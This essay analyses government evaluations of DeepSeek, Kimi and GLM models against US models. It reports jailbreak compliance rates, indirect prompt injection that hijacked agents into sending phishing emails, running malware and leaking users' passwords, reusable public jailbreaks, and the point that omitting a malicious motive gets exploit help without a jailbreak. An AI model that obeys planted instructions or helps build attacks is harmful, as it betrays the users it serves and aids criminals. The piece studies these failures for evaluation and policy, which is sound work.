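CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of the 19 benchmarks measured ability or cost. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for the US reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. The announcement does not name the technique or give the number of requests.

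CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An agent is a model that uses tools such as email to carry out a task. An attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in material it will read, which NIST's taxonomy calls indirect prompt injection. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. The DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the US agents in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

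The jailbreak and hijacking results are easy to confuse because both involve a ratio of about 12 (94% is about 12 times 8%). But the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a hijacking.

Because DeepSeek's weights are open, a criminal can download them and remove the refusals by fine-tuning, so it makes little difference to him whether a jailbreak works 94% or 8% of the time. A business that uses the same model to sort its email has no reason to weaken the model and needs it to resist planted instructions. The hijacking figure is therefore more useful to a business choosing a model, although the jailbreak figure still indicates how easily an unskilled user could misuse one.

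### Kimi, GLM and newer DeepSeek models

CAISI published five more evaluations of Chinese models by the end of 2026, and the first two contained no jailbreak scores. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1, and measured how far the model repeated Communist Party positions. The following May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models, and reported on its abilities and cost.

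FAR.AI, the nonprofit that estimated the cost of universal jailbreaks, filled the gap on V4 Pro. Its *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on V4 Pro. The same text worked for many requests, so people with little skill could reuse it.

CAISI tested safeguards again in July 2026, this time on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its method in much more detail than the 2025 announcement did, and its results are mixed.

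| Subject | What CAISI ran | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, even with the jailbreak |
| Building software exploits as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Questions alone and with a public jailbreak | Answered more than US models and fewer than other Chinese models |
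| Agent hijacking | The best of 31 public attacks for each model | Never hijacked |

CAISI chose one jailbreak for each model and measured how often it worked. This is stricter than the method behind Zou and colleagues' highest figures, which counted a success if any of four attacks worked. But CAISI does not say whether it chose the jailbreaks using separate requests, as it did for the hijacking attacks. If it chose and scored them on the same 30 requests, the rates would be somewhat too high. Each request also changes a model's rate by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

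CAISI then used a program to search for hijacking attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. The test covered one task and one place to hide the instructions, and in its summary, CAISI describes GLM-5.2 only as "potentially more robust".

These findings make it harder to dismiss CAISI's work as advocacy, since an agency that wanted only to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to have publicized that one of them resisted every public hijacking attack. Claims about "Chinese models" can also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek's most secure model failed badly in September 2025, but less than a year later a model from another Chinese company refused most of the hacking requests.

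Later in July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network, but gives no jailbreak rate.

The fifth evaluation, published on 17 September, covered Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic and had run their own attacks on the model. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat of that comparison would be stronger evidence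 than the original.

### Filters on one side only

CAISI states in its 2026 report that it tested the US and Chinese models under different conditions. It accessed Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through their developers' ordinary services, with all the filters the public would encounter, including classifiers for particular subjects. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' hosted services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

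*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so the 2025 test had at least part of this design. A gap measured this way reflects both how well each company trained its model to refuse and the safeguards around the model when someone uses it. Anthropic's tests suggest that the effect of these safeguards can be very large, since its classifiers stopped most automated attacks without any change to the underlying model.

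CAISI defends its method by saying that it tested each model as people would deploy it. That is a reasonable comparison for a company choosing between a hosted American service and a Chinese model run on its own servers. But it is weak evidence that Chinese developers train their models less carefully, because an American open-weight model would also lose its filters if run that way.

Including a US open-weight model in the comparison could separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. The 2025 evaluation included one, gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement gives only a combined figure of 8% for the US reference models, so it does not show how gpt-oss compared with the hosted models. The 2026 safeguard tests included no US open-weight model. Comparing the two countries' hosted services would also be useful.

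The US models CAISI tested also came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The American average would probably have been worse if CAISI had included Grok and Gemini, whose 2026 versions FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply.

Z.ai told Reuters that it screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model's work and trains it to reject malicious tasks, as Baptista and Chen report. Critics replied that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's hosted service, but they don't cover copies that people run themselves.

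CAISI did not test any models that had been modified to remove their refusals, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model. A good score for GLM-5.2 is therefore weak evidence that a determined attacker couldn't misuse it.

### Compliance and capability

The 2025 jailbreak figure counts responses to malicious requests, some of which may be useless to an attacker. CAISI partly addressed this in 2026 by also measuring how many relevant keywords each answer contained. The best jailbreak got past refusals but tended to make GLM-5.2's answers on hacking less detailed. However, counting keywords does not show whether instructions work, and CAISI says its biology test does not assess accuracy.

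Another weakness of refusal scores is that they can depend on whether a request states a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 usually refused when one did, but when CAISI gave it a vulnerable program and asked it to build an exploit, it worked through all ten tasks without objecting. An attacker could therefore get this help without a jailbreak by leaving out the motive. Training a model to refuse such requests is hard because defenders also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is.

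Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, and CAISI treated US and Chinese models more evenly in them. For its main capability scores in 2026, it switched off the extra filters on the closed US models so that refusals would not lower their scores, but every model kept its safety training. On a test of exploit writing, Kimi K3 scored 32% and never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in 41 attempts. The strongest US models achieved it in an average of 20 of 41 attempts.

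In one of ten attempts, K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own. This result is much stronger evidence of danger than a high compliance rate, although K3 did worse than the American models.

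The gap between US and Chinese models is also shrinking, so missing safeguards matter sooner. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and UK AISI reached the same view on narrow hacking tasks. Four months would be very short for the "policymaking runway" that NTIA was counting on in 2024.

### From test scores to policy

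Jailbreak scores were part of the policy argument about DeepSeek before CAISI published any. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, cited a test by the technology company Cisco in which DeepSeek failed to block a single harmful prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%. These separate figures show a large difference between two American models, which CAISI's single figure for "U.S. reference models" would not show. The commentary also states that DeepSeek is 11 times more likely to be "exploited by cybercriminals", but a test of prompts could not establish this prediction about what criminals will do.

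NIST wrote in its September 2025 announcement that DeepSeek's shortcomings in security and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. In the same announcement, Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He treated a possible risk as certain and extended findings about three DeepSeek models to foreign AI in general, although CAISI had tested no French or Canadian models, for example.

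Lutnick also emphasised DeepSeek's weakness, writing on X that it "lags far behind", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. This weakens the case for using the jailbreak score as a warning about misuse, because a model that is worse at hacking gives less help to a hacker when it complies. The hijacking result does not have this problem, because even an incompetent agent can send a user's password to a stranger.

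Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction saying the evaluation confirmed that Chinese models are "easier to subvert". That fairly describes the DeepSeek results, but it generalizes from one company's models to all Chinese models. The later GLM-5.2 results gave a reason to be more careful about generalizing.

In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd used the findings to defend CAISI. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House was reining in the unit, and Budd wrote to two senior officials about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its results. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites the DeepSeek evaluation as research that helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". "Platforms" suggests DeepSeek's app or hosted service, but CAISI had tested downloaded weights. The letter mentions neither a success rate nor the difference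 in filters. CAISI did continue to publish, with a report on GLM-5.2 dated 12 days after the letter, but the dates alone don't show that the letter had any effect.

Government decisions on whether to use DeepSeek were based on concerns other than jailbreaks. In an assessment that predates CAISI's test, the Tennessee State Government warned of "numerous critical risks" from official use, such as leaks of privileged information, interception of data and malware. Most of these risks concern where data goes and who can read it, and would remain even if DeepSeek refused every harmful request. Calls in Congress for tighter export controls in response to DeepSeek also predate the test, and were based partly on the company's reported use of restricted Nvidia chips. A jailbreak score adds little to the case for such controls, because a shortage of chips would not make a model refuse more. CAISI's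 estimates of how far Chinese models lag in ability are more relevant to export controls.

CAISI's tests can now influence federal purchasing more directly. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a federal AI service. If officials use jailbreak scores there, they will need to decide whether to test each model with the filters it would have in government use. A Chinese or American open-weight model could perform very differently behind an agency's own filters than it did in CAISI's tests, which used the weights alone.
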